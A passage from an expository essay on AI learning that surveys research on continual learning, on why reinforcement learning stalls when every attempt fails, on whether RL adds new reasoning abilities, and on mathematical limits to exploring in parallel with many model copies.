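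*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) comes close to a direct test of the question about ten copies. It covers six negotiation tasks, including haggling over second-hand goods, agreeing on a job contract and finding a time for a meeting. A model with 4 billion weights learned the tasks one after another, in three different orders. Separately, six specialists learned one task each, and five of them then taught a single student by distillation. The student was nearly as good as the sixth specialist, which had not taught it.

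| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Six specialists, each on its own task | 0.619 |
| In turn, in an order chosen to help | 0.627 |
| Separately, then distilled into one model | 0.597 |
| In turn, in a random order | about 0.58 |
| In turn, in an order chosen to hurt | 0.562 |

Learning separately was slightly worse than learning in a good order and slightly better than learning in a random order, although repeated evaluations varied by almost as much as its advantage over the random order. It also needed far fewer steps in series. Six stages of up to 200 updates each require up to 1,200 in series, while specialists training in parallel require up to 200, and distillation took another 60.

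The designers chose the good order after training all six specialists and measuring how each skill affected the others, so they had information that a model learning from scratch would not have. For example, training on meetings roughly halved the model's score at haggling over second-hand goods, so they put meetings first.

Training one model on the tasks in turn also produced gains that separate copies could not have made. While the model trained on two tasks about dividing up goods, its score on meetings rose from 0.62 to 0.76 without further practice at meetings. The copy trained only on meetings scored 0.54. A copy that practises one skill misses any improvement that training on the others would have brought, and distillation afterwards recovers little of it.

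### What deployed products do

According to Transformer, the weights of leading models at the start of 2026 stayed fixed after release. Claude, for example, kept what it had learned about a user in a separate database and looked it up when needed. Google let business customers adapt its Gemini models by training a small set of extra weights without changing the main ones. This method works for small adjustments but not for large new skills.

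Forgetting is only one reason to keep weights fixed. If every conversation changed a model, malicious users could teach it to be racist. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has also pointed out that safety tests done before release might no longer apply to a model that keeps learning.

Google has published two research designs that change some weights during use. Titans adds a small memory module that updates itself when the input is surprising. Nested Learning combines layers that change quickly with others that change slowly. HOPE, the model built to demonstrate Nested Learning, had at most 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the approach probably just made models forget a little less.

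Patel reports that Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions programmers accept. Its users all give it practice and feedback on the same skill. In his 2026 essay, Patel had not yet seen a product whose weights learned different things for different users, since a single session gives today's training methods too few examples.

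Patel expects this to change by the end of 2027. In his forecast, an AI system works alongside someone for a week and gets a thumbs up or down. If the work was good, the base model absorbs the lessons through self-distillation or some other method.

### Retraining each generation

Some people think AI doesn't need to learn continually. Nobody remembers an ancestor's life, but humanity has accumulated knowledge over thousands of years because each generation teaches the next. An AI company could do something similar by having a million copies work for a week and training the next model on their experiences a month later. Patel describes a related argument that if context windows grew to hold six months of work, a model could learn a job without changing its weights. According to Transformer, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote that scaling up existing systems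 would produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning.

One objection is that retraining may make errors in the experience permanent. A model learns nothing from its own unselected output, because it already predicts that output as well as anything could. But if the records favour its likelier answers, repeated retraining makes it more confident in those answers, even when they are wrong.

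This objection is strong for subjects where the model has only its own reasoning to go on, but weaker for work that can be tested in the world. A cracked pot or a failed program shows that something was wrong, and a company can train on the checked results while leaving out the reasoning that led nowhere. Scientists do much the same when they turn laboratory notebooks into papers and then textbooks.

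Patel also argues that much of what makes an employee useful is specific to one company, such as how its teams fit together or which of its projects tend to go wrong. A training run shared by all users cannot capture all of this. Notes can capture some of it, so the disagreement is partly about how much of a job can be written down.

Retraining also takes time, which matters most when discoveries build on one another. If notes are enough to pass on each firing's results, the potters' twenty rounds can still take as little as twenty days. But if each round depends on a skill that only retraining can pass on, and a new model comes out once a month, the same search takes more than a year and a half.

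## Why learning stalls when no attempt succeeds

A model learns nothing about a problem from practice when every attempt fails. Copies of a model that are looking for a new capability start in this position.

### A group in which every attempt fails

The advantage formula given earlier comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show why it stalls on a problem that is too hard. Each group of attempts moves the weights along the sum

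Σ Aᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ)

Here Aᵢ is the advantage of attempt i, π(yᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to that attempt, and ∇log π(yᵢ) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that attempt more likely. When every attempt fails, every advantage is zero, so the sum is zero. An attempt that went wrong only at the last step then has no effect, just like one that was nonsense throughout. Other problems in the batch may still change the weights, but if every attempt at those fails too, the grades don't change the weights.

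*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run that stalled in this way. A model with 14 billion parameters trained on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software. In nearly every group of attempts, all of them failed, and only about 5 percent of attempts passed any test. The developers had already removed the instabilities that ruined earlier runs, and this run was still stable after 146 steps, but the model had gained no new ability to fix bugs.

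### The odds of a first success

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^G

Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model gets each step right half the time, and the verifier grades only the final result. Then p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is (1/2)²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. About one in 65,500 groups of 16 attempts contains a success. Running 1,048,576 attempts gives a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

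A first success takes 1/p attempts on average, and this number doubles with every extra step. The last column of the table assumes 10,000 copies and one minute per attempt.

| Steps | Average attempts to first success | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 minute |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 75 days |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 209 years |

All these attempts could run in a single round, but their number is the problem. Doubling the number of copies allows for just one more step.

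Getting better at the individual steps helps far more. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes all 20 about once in eight attempts, which is often enough for it to learn from ordinary practice. A moderately better base model can therefore make a hopeless task trainable. Partial feedback also helps a lot. If a verifier could grade each step separately, the model would need only about 40 attempts in total, though it would have to work out the steps one after another.

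Real tasks are less regular than this. A model can often correct a mistake, and a single hard step may cause most of the failures. But the exponential growth still applies when many uncertain steps all have to go right before the model gets any reward.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If training depends on successful attempts, it may only make a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@256 or pass@1024 gives a rough idea of which problems a model can solve at all. A model that has gained new abilities should still outperform the model it was trained from even when both get many attempts.

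*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning usually doesn't increase a model's reasoning capacity. It compared models of 7 to 32 billion weights, mostly from the Qwen family, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models had higher pass@1, the share of problems solved in one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts per problem, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On a mathematics benchmark called Minerva, the original 32-billion-weight model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

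Lucky guesses could produce this pattern, since flawed reasoning sometimes leads to the right number. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the hardest school-level word problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution used sound reasoning.

Two later experiments also found that the untrained model already had most of the ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) picked out 29 word problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when it had 64 attempts at each. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a model with 4 billion weights whose score on 120 problems from the AIME, a competition for American school students, rose from 10.0 to 19.3 percent with training. They had the untrained model write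 the solutions, but used the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the untrained model's. This changed about 4 percent of the tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the improvement. Just making the untrained model begin with "Alright" recovered 35 percent of it.

Each of those few tokens still changed everything the untrained model wrote after it, and the solutions became nearly twice as long. Much of mathematical skill may lie in choosing well at a few decisive points.

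### Longer training and ProRL

Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA disagreed in their 2025 work on ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They argued that original models catch up mainly in subjects where earlier training was already strong, and that long, varied training can expand what a model can do in other subjects. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) note in *RL Grokking Recipe* that ProRL's evidence came from tasks the starting model did badly on, such as two-dimensional puzzles made of letters.

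NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a model with 1.5 billion weights in this way, on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The training took around 16,000 GPU-hours and raised pass@1 scores by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 54.8 in logic puzzles. Even this training, like Tencent's, discarded problems on which every attempt in a group failed.

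Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, then tested two ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Four of the eight authors had also worked on ProRL. When asked to colour a graph so that no neighbours match, the first ProRL model was right 96 percent of the time with one attempt, compared with 12 percent for the starting model. With 2,048 attempts, both models solved every puzzle. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the trained model was well ahead with one attempt but 10 points behind with 1,024. It kept its lead on three other kinds of puzzle, however many attempts the starting model had.

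Across 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never solved, and failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved. The rates are closer than the counts, because the starting model had left only 841 questions unsolved. The trained model solved about 6 percent of those and failed to solve about 7 percent of the rest. Some of the changes in both directions must be due to chance, because a question that a model solves on average once in 1,000 attempts will go unsolved in more than a third of tests with 1,000 attempts.

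Language models give every possible answer some probability, however small, so any task a model "cannot do" is one it does too rarely to notice. A task with a one-in-a-million chance of success looks impossible in a test with 1,024 attempts. The question for exploration is whether training can make the model reliable at such a task without needing a million attempts.

### Building a new ability from parts

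Reinforcement learning can produce new reasoning strategies, at least in small, controlled settings. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on strings of letters, so they knew exactly what its data contained. The data showed only single rules, such as replacing "dff" with "b". The model then had to reduce long strings to one letter within 256 tokens. It could solve easy problems within that limit by applying one rule at a time, but harder problems needed shortcuts that combined several rules in one step, and the data never showed such shortcuts.

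On the two hardest levels, the untrained model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts, even though the training set didn't include any that hard. Most of the training problems were easy enough to solve one rule at a time, and the first successes came from these. The model became more reliable at applying single rules, then started merging them. After about 12,500 updates, steps that merged rules were more common than steps that applied only one.

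The shortcuts depended on the model's original data showing reductions that followed one another in chains. They hardly developed when the data contained a similar number of reductions but fewer chains. Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained an existing model with 4 billion weights to simplify logic circuits. The trained model solved 57 of 160 difficult circuits within 16 attempts, while the starting version rarely solved any of them in 1,024. The trained model also used one kind of shortcut that no training problem had required.

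These results are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems mostly improves reliability, as Yue and colleagues found. It can build a new skill when the model already has the component skills and easier problems reward it for using them. If a component is missing, such as any way of telling why a pot cracked, the same process can't build the new skill.

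### Easier problems and partial credit

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a model with 1.5 billion weights a map in which ten roads, each with ten points, led out from a centre. The model had to give the route to one end point, and it never succeeded. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, and so did three methods designed for sparse rewards or better use of each attempt. Two of these, including one meant to help with this problem, graded each intermediate step by how often attempts continuing from it succeeded. When all the continuations fail, every step gets the same grade, so the model can't learn which steps are better. The simplest remedy is to practise on an easier version of the task first.

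Mixing in maps with five roads of five points solved the problem without any change to the training method. Other easy maps didn't help. With only two roads, the model learned to check two roads and stop. When the roads had only two points, it learned to look up the answer directly. An easier version helps only if it requires the same method as the hard one, and choosing such a version usually takes some idea of that method.

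Sun and colleagues found the same thing with puzzles adapted from *Manufactoria*, a computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in it. Practice on one family of pattern-matching puzzles led to success on another, but practice on equally difficult puzzles about reading colours as numbers did not.

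In one experiment, a model with 4 billion weights had solved none of the target puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and training with all-or-nothing grades did not help. The researchers then gave partial credit, grading each program by the fraction of its tests that it passed. This soon stopped helping, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test, but the model now had occasional full successes. When they switched back to all-or-nothing grades, its success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 steps, or roughly 350,000 attempts, then jumped to nearly 100 percent.

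A forecast based on the first 400 of those steps would have been badly wrong, so a long plateau doesn't prove that exploration has failed. But a plateau may not end in a breakthrough. On a harder family of puzzles, the same treatment raised partial scores slightly and never produced a full success.

Partial credit assumes that a higher score means the model is getting closer to a solution. This is often true of programs, which can pass some tests before they pass all of them. It is less reliable for pottery, because a pot that cracks late in the cooling may be nearly right, or it may have a different fault that no adjustment to the cooling will fix.

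### Demonstrations and hints

Another way to get a first success is to show the model solved examples. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) placed two solved examples before half of the training problems, then steadily reduced that share to zero. They tested this on Q, a terse programming language used in finance. The starting model solved none of the test problems, and only 0.4 percent when given examples without training. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the success rate to 5.0 percent. Training with the temporary examples raised it to 26.3 percent, and the model no longer needed them at the end.

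The method needed 50 working Q programs, so somebody already had the skill. The examples also lowered scores in some cases, such as from 8.7 to 1.7 percent on a matrix puzzle with a different training algorithm.

Cai and colleagues used demonstrations more selectively. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem and picked 20 problems that it solved very rarely or not at all. A stronger model wrote worked solutions to these 20, and the weaker model was trained on them before resuming reinforcement learning. They ran this cycle three times. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion weights, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable.

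Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised one model's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2 to 36.7 percent, a higher score than the new method produced, but lowered another's from 20 to 10 percent. The finding that ordinary training adds no abilities therefore depends on the model.

Hints require less knowledge than full solutions. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had a cheap model suggest two techniques for each mathematics problem, such as "generating functions", without solving the problem or checking whether the suggestions were good. Different attempts then used different techniques. Eight attempts per problem with hints led to an average score of 48.9 percent, about the same as 32 attempts without hints (48.7 percent), and used about a third of the computation. Without hints, going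 from 32 to 64 attempts lowered the score to 45.1 percent. Randomly chosen hints worked better than those ranked most promising, which suggests that the benefit came from variety.

A hint helps if it makes a rare solution more likely. If suggesting a technique raises the chance of success from one in a million to one in a thousand, the expected number of attempts falls from a million to a thousand. But the list of techniques to suggest has to include one that works. Such lists are easy to write for school mathematics, but nobody can name the technique for a pottery glaze that has never been made.

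### Rewards for novelty

When there are no examples to imitate and no useful partial score, a training program can reward a model for trying something different. Failed attempts then receive different grades, so the advantages are no longer all zero. This approach assumes that unusual attempts are more likely to lead to success. In a task with 20 uncertain steps, there are far more new ways to fail than to succeed, so a model can collect novelty rewards indefinitely without getting closer to a solution.

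*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests a related method. Training often penalises a model for drifting away from its starting version, and the usual penalty is especially severe on answers to which the starting version gave very low probability. The new method uses a penalty that allows such answers and adds a reward for spreading probability over many different answers. On 2025 AIME problems that a 7-billion-weight starting model had never solved, pass@1024 was 47.9 percent with this method and 16.6 percent with the usual penalty. With a 3-billion-weight model, the method showed no advantage on the 2024 problems.

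Each of these sets contained only around ten problems, so one or two lucky solutions could change the percentages a lot. Choosing problems that the starting model had failed also favours any model tested afterwards, because the starting model might have solved some of them on a second try. The new penalty is valuable because it lets a model keep an unusual solution, but the model must find that solution first.

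### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Most of these experiments used models with between 1 and 14 billion weights. The best systems of 2026 are far stronger and have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), Andreas Maier describes an AI-generated proof of how fast the number of steps needed to multiply tables of numbers must grow as the tables get larger. Many researchers had expected a different answer. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), Sophie Huiberts reports that OpenAI's systems also settled what Huiberts regards as the two big open problems in optimization. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved with AI in the same month, November.

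No training data contained these proofs, so limits measured on small models don't carry over to the strongest ones. This is partly because a model that gets single steps right much more often can complete far longer chains of steps. Mathematics also has an unusually good verifier. A proof checker such as Lean, which passed the disproof of the Hirsch conjecture, accepts or rejects an argument automatically. It can check a lemma before the rest of the proof exists, so a system doesn't have to get everything right in one attempt. The search also needs to succeed only once, so a system can throw away a million failed proofs and keep the one that works, without any change to its weights.

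The proofs still drew on earlier human work. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, the outside experts who accepted OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that the proof did not properly credit the research it relied on. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) describes AI-assisted searches that broke records for elliptic curves with a technique the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Abdulsalam and colleagues saw something similar on a tiny scale, where a model combined familiar steps into something new. A finished proof doesn't show how much of the ability came from reading mathematics and how much from reinforcement learning, so that part of the dispute remains open.

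### Subjects without a good verifier

Mathematicians had also stated these problems precisely before any AI system attempted them. In many other subjects, deciding what counts as success is part of the work, and checking an attempt may take longer than making it.

Skill in checkable subjects carries over only partly to open-ended conversation. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained several models with the same number of problems but different kinds of reward. Training on checkable answers improved reasoning, but its benefits for conversation levelled off far below those of training with a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model also greatly improved reasoning and coding. But because a reward model learns from human judgements, it may not reliably judge work that nobody has seen before.

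Models can sometimes learn from unreliable grades. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained models using answer keys that contained errors, or substitutes for correct answers that the models generated themselves. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science, where their earlier training was strong, but not on graph problems. Llama models didn't improve in any of the three subjects, and often reached right answers through reasoning that didn't support them. Unreliable grades therefore worked best where models already knew a lot, which is where exploration matters least.

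## How far exploration can be done in parallel

A combination lock shows how far extra copies of an AI system can speed up a search that has several stages. Suppose the lock has 12 digits, every copy has its own lock set to the same combination, and entering one combination is one trial. If a wrong combination gives no sign of how close it was, the copies may have to try all 10¹² possibilities. These trials don't depend on one another, so a trillion copies could run them all in a single round.

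Now suppose that after each trial the lock shows how many digits are right before the first mistake. Ten copies can find the first digit in one round by each trying a different one, so they need 12 rounds for the whole combination. A hundred copies can try every pair of digits at once, so they find two digits per round.

| Copies | Digits found per round | Rounds | Trials in total |
|---|---|---|---|
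| 10 | 1 | 12 | 120 |
| 100 | 2 | 6 | 600 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 3 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 6 | 2 | 2 million |
| 1 trillion | 12 | 1 | 1 trillion |

Finding the next j digits in one round takes one copy for each of the 10ʲ possible strings, so m copies find log₁₀ m digits per round. For a lock with L digits, the number of rounds R is therefore

R = L / log₁₀ m

rounded up if necessary. Equivalently, opening the lock in R rounds takes 10^(L/R) copies, so halving the number of rounds means squaring the number of copies. The first few copies help a lot, because a single copy trying one digit at a time could need more than 100 rounds. Later ones help much less. On a long lock, a billion copies need only a third fewer rounds than a million.

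The feedback reduces the number of trials from a trillion to 120, but it also means the copies must find the digits in order. As in the search for the clay's cracking temperature, the number of copies needed rises steeply as the number of rounds falls.

### Tasks with many steps

A cleverer strategy can't avoid this price. Barnea, Levy and Mansour (2026), in *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration*, proved this for tasks in which each trial has H steps and each step offers a choice of A actions. The agents share everything they have seen after each round, and they have to learn how the environment works well enough to plan for any goal in it. Any method that uses R rounds, with R smaller than H, needs at least on the order of

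A^((H−1)/R) / R

agents in each round.

The proof uses a task much like the lock, in which one wrong action leads to a dead end. Since the right sequence is unknown at the start, on average only one in A of the agents still on the path chooses correctly at each step, whatever strategy they use. Out of m agents, an average of m/A are left after one step, m/A² after two, and m/Aʰ after h. Unless m is enormous, probably none reaches the end in the first round.

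With H rounds, the number of agents no longer has to grow exponentially. Barnea and colleagues give a method that explores one step per round. In each round, it uses data from earlier rounds to steer agents to the situations they can reach at the next step. There, the agents try every action and record what follows. The method ignores situations that agents almost never reach, because these hardly affect the result.

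The guarantee describes how the number of agents grows, and it is a poor guide to how many a real project would need. The number is proportional to S⁶H⁶A/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, where S is the number of possible situations and ε is the error allowed. For the 12-digit lock, with an allowed error of 0.1, the formula gives about 190 billion agents, although ten are enough. The figure is so high partly because the formula has to cover every environment of that size, including those where the same action can have different results. It is still unknown whether exploring in parallel requires such high powers of S and H.

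Most real tasks have far too many situations to list. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks where d numerical features describe every situation and action, and the chances of what happens next are a weighted sum of those features. Agents can then apply what they learn in one situation to others like it. In each *deployment*, the agents run N trials with a strategy chosen beforehand. The strategy can include random choices and can react to anything that happens within a trial. Even so, when N grows only polynomially with the size of the task, the number of deployments must be at least on the order of

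H / log_d(NH)

Suppose d is 10, each trial has 100 steps, and each deployment has a million trials. The logarithm is then 8. Running a thousand times as many trials raises it to 11, which lowers the bound by only about a quarter.

Agents that don't yet know how to get through one stage can learn only a little about later stages. Huang and colleagues give the example of a medical treatment with several stages. Patients may drop out if the early treatment doesn't work, so doctors get few chances to study the later stages. Similarly, a beginner at Breakout, a video game in which players knock down a wall of bricks, cannot practise on a nearly cleared wall.

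*Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for agents that also have to perform well while they learn. Over K trials, such agents need at least on the order of H/log_A(K) + log₂ log₂(K) batches. The second term is only about five for a trillion trials. The proof joins many locks in a chain, each too long to open by luck in K trials, so every lock needs at least one new batch.

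A task with H dependent steps can often be explored in about H rounds with few extra trials. Qiao and Wang (2022), in *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, designed a method that uses H rounds, and its guarantee on the total number of trials matches the best known one for methods that can adapt after every trial. For each step, the method finds a single randomised strategy that covers all the features, and it assumes that such a strategy exists. In the worst case, however, finishing in far fewer than H rounds takes exponentially more copies.

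### Choosing among options

Some searches have only one step. For example, a team of potters may want to know which of 1,000 glazes survives most often. Researchers call this a *bandit* problem, after slot machines with unknown payouts. The results depend partly on luck, so each glaze needs several tests. The potters could run all the tests at once, but if they see results as they arrive, they can drop the bad glazes early and use the remaining tests on the best few.

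*Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hillel, Koren and colleagues, 2013) works out how much speed a team loses when its members rarely share results. Each of k players tests options one after another and can react to their own results. If the players communicate only once, at the end, they can find a good option about √k times faster than a single player, so 10,000 players are only about 100 times as fast as one. In general, no method does better with that single round of communication.

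A simple vote would not speed up the search, because each player would still have to solve the whole problem to cast a useful vote. Hillel and colleagues instead give each player a random 6/√k of the options. Each player spends half its time finding the best option in its selection and the other half testing that option further. Each player has a much smaller problem, and the selections overlap enough that about 2√k players should name the option that is best overall. The players then consider only options that more than √k of them named, and pick the one with the highest average result.

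With more communication, the players can get the full k-fold speed-up, apart from logarithmic factors. After the first exchange, they drop every option that seems worse than the best by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. After the second, they drop those that seem worse by more than 0.25, and the margin keeps halving with each exchange. The number of exchanges grows with log(1/ε), where ε is how far the final choice may fall short of the best. An ε of 0.01 takes about seven exchanges.

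Tao, Zhang and Zhou (2019), in *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction*, filled in the range between these extremes. They count rounds as the number of communications plus one. If the team has a fixed amount of time, K agents working for R rounds can achieve a speed-up of about K^((R−1)/R), again apart from logarithmic factors. For a million agents, this means:

| Rounds | Approximate speed-up |
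|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 100,000 |

They also proved that a nearly full speed-up with K agents takes at least on the order of ln K / ln ln K rounds, which is about five for a million agents, ignoring the unknown constant. The problem is hard when half of the options are well behind the best, a quarter are half as far behind, an eighth are half as far behind again, and so on. Close rivals need many tests, but the agents can't identify them until they have removed most of the other options.

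These losses are relative to a searcher who saves tests by adapting. When all the options are nearly equal, adapting saves little, and the players can test every option the same number of times and divide the tests among themselves. Hillel and colleagues note that this is close to optimal if the only aim is to do well in the worst case. A company that can easily run many tests could therefore finish in a single round by accepting that some tests will be wasted.

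A long chain of discoveries is a much bigger obstacle to parallel exploration than a large number of possibilities. A million copies of an AI system need only a few rounds to choose among options, but a task with many dependent steps can need a number of rounds roughly proportional to its length.

### Copies that repeat one another

Ten copies find one digit per round only if they try ten different digits. Copies with the same weights and information may all choose the same digit, in which case ten are no faster than one. If each copy chooses at random, at least one is right in about 65 percent of rounds, so they need about 18 rounds instead of 12, ignoring lucky guesses at later digits. With thirty copies choosing at random, at least one is right in 96 percent of rounds, so extra copies can largely make up for the lack of coordination.

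Random choices work less well when a trial has many steps. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018), in *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a line of 100 positions with a large reward at one end and a large penalty at the other. The agents started in the middle, did not know which end was which, and had 150 moves each. Agents that made a new random guess about which end had the reward before every move wandered back and forth, and even very large teams hardly ever reached either end.

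Agents that never guess at random can fail by all exploring the same place. In another test, each agent chose one of ten corridors and saw the reward only at the far end. Some agents used a common method for a single explorer, which is to go wherever the reward could plausibly be highest. They were slightly more uncertain about some corridors than others, so they all went down the same corridor until enough had reported back. It took 100,000 of these agents to match the average result of 100 agents that spread out.

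Dimakopoulou and Van Roy conclude that a team explores well only if its members try different things, stick with a plan long enough to learn from it, and still respond to what the others find. Their solution, *seed sampling*, gives each agent some random numbers at the start, which it keeps throughout. For each option, the agent combines its own random number z with the team's current estimate μ and uncertainty σ:

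agent's guess = μ + σz

Suppose the team estimates that a glaze survives 60 percent of firings, with an uncertainty of 10 points. A copy with a z of 1.2 for that glaze acts as if the figure were 72 percent, while a copy with a z of −0.5 acts as if it were 55. Each copy fires the glaze it guesses is most likely to survive, so different copies try different glazes. After more firings change the estimate to 58 percent and cut the uncertainty to 2 points, the two copies' guesses are 60.4 and 57 percent. The guesses are now much closer, and they moved only because of the new data, since each copy kept the same z.

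In a harder test, 10,000 agents looked for the most rewarding ten-step path through a network of 100 points. Agents that always chose the most promising path lost 50 percent more reward than agents using seed sampling, and those that kept making new random guesses lost 191 percent more. The 2018 paper *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* extends seed sampling to a simulated cart with a pole. In its tests, large teams using seed sampling earned a high reward within 20 seconds of learning, while adding agents helped the other methods slowly or not at all.

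Cisneros-Velarde, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *One Policy is Enough*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They proved that a team whose members all follow the same strategy can learn almost as fast as any team could, as long as there are no more agents than rounds. The shared strategy changes after every round to favour whatever is still uncertain, and chance events can take the agents to different places within a round. For K rounds with P agents, the guarantee limits the error to roughly

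1/√(KP) + 1/K

leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the task. The first term falls as the total number of trials grows, but the second depends only on the number of rounds. Suppose a team can run a million trials. With 10,000 rounds of 100 agents, the terms are 0.001 and 0.0001. With 20 rounds of 50,000 agents, the first is still 0.001 but the second is 0.05.

Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues note that AlphaZero easily meets their condition because it had far more rounds of practice than processors, but a search with a few slow rounds and a huge number of copies, like the potters', does not meet it. A formula for the largest possible error can't prove that a shared strategy fails in such a search, but the work on deployments gives a reason to expect problems. Huang and colleagues found that if every agent must follow the same strategy with no random choices, the number of deployments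 has to grow with d × H, because each deployment explores only about one feature of one step. Randomised strategies can explore many features at once and need only about H deployments.

Language models already pick each word partly by chance, but two attempts can still express the same idea in different words. This may be why the varied hints in the experiment by Lee and colleagues helped so much.

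Some researchers now train language models to explore in parallel. *DPEPO* (2026) gives one agent several copies of an environment, all with the same starting point. At each step, the agent chooses which copies to act in and what to do in each, so it can avoid repeating itself. *ParaAgent* (2026) trains a model with 4 billion weights to use several software tools at once, look at all the results, and plan the next batch. On two tests of tool use, the model had a higher average success rate than systems based on GPT-4.1, an older and much larger model, and needed fewer than four batches per task. The gains came mainly from choosing better actions. The training used simulated tools, which respond faster and more predictably than many real ones.

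Groups of language models may not develop this kind of coordination on their own. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had to find out what their peers were good at. The agents often settled into short-sighted patterns of interaction and missed better partners. A method that explicitly guided their choice of partner improved their exploration and their results. Choosing a partner differs from choosing an experiment, but both require an agent to try options that don't look best at first.

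### Knowledge that shortens the search

The lock is a worst case because its digits are random, so no amount of reasoning helps to predict them. Real subjects have patterns, and a searcher who knows them can rule out most options without a trial. If b plausible options remain at each step, the rule for the lock becomes

R = L × log b / log m

With ten options per digit, opening a 12-digit lock in one round takes a trillion copies of a model, each trying one combination. If background knowledge narrows each digit to two options, it takes 4,096 copies. In chemistry, for example, a model that knows more could therefore save more time than a very large increase in the number of copies.

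It also helps to know in advance how hard the problem is. A team comparing two glazes needs few firings if one is much better and many if they are nearly equal. A team that doesn't know which is true can start with a small batch and run larger ones until the answer is clear, but this takes several rounds. *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (Tuynman and Degenne, 2025) showed that the number of batches such a team needs to avoid wasting tests grows roughly with the logarithm of the difficulty. A team that knows the difficulty needs at most five. The number of batches matters in medical trials, where doctors may have to wait months to see a treatment's effect.

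Sometimes a team can change the task so that its stages no longer depend on one another. If each dial of the lock clicked at its right digit, whatever the other dials showed, ten copies could find the combination in one round by trying all zeros, all ones, and so on. Huang and colleagues note that fewer deployments may be enough if trials can start from points throughout the task. Some potters could test glazes on factory-made pots while others are still looking for a clay mixture that survives firing. A glaze that suits factory clay may crack on the valley's clay, so the potters would have to retest the best glazes, but they would have far fewer left to try.

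A few batches of trials aren't always enough to learn a task efficiently, even when its general structure is known. *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studied tasks in which the value of each choice is a weighted sum of d known features. The number of batches needed to learn these tasks efficiently must grow with d, though possibly only as slowly as log log d, so splitting the trials into two batches instead of one may not be enough.

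Real tasks can also be harder than the lock, which always shows exactly how many leading digits are right. A potter has to work out from a broken pot whether the clay, the glaze or the cooling was at fault. If the uncertainty comes from chance, the copies can fire the same mixture many times in one round and compare the results. But more firings won't correct a misreading that all the copies share, so they may spend several rounds adjusting the glaze when the fault is in the clay.

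## How much AI systems learn from each trial

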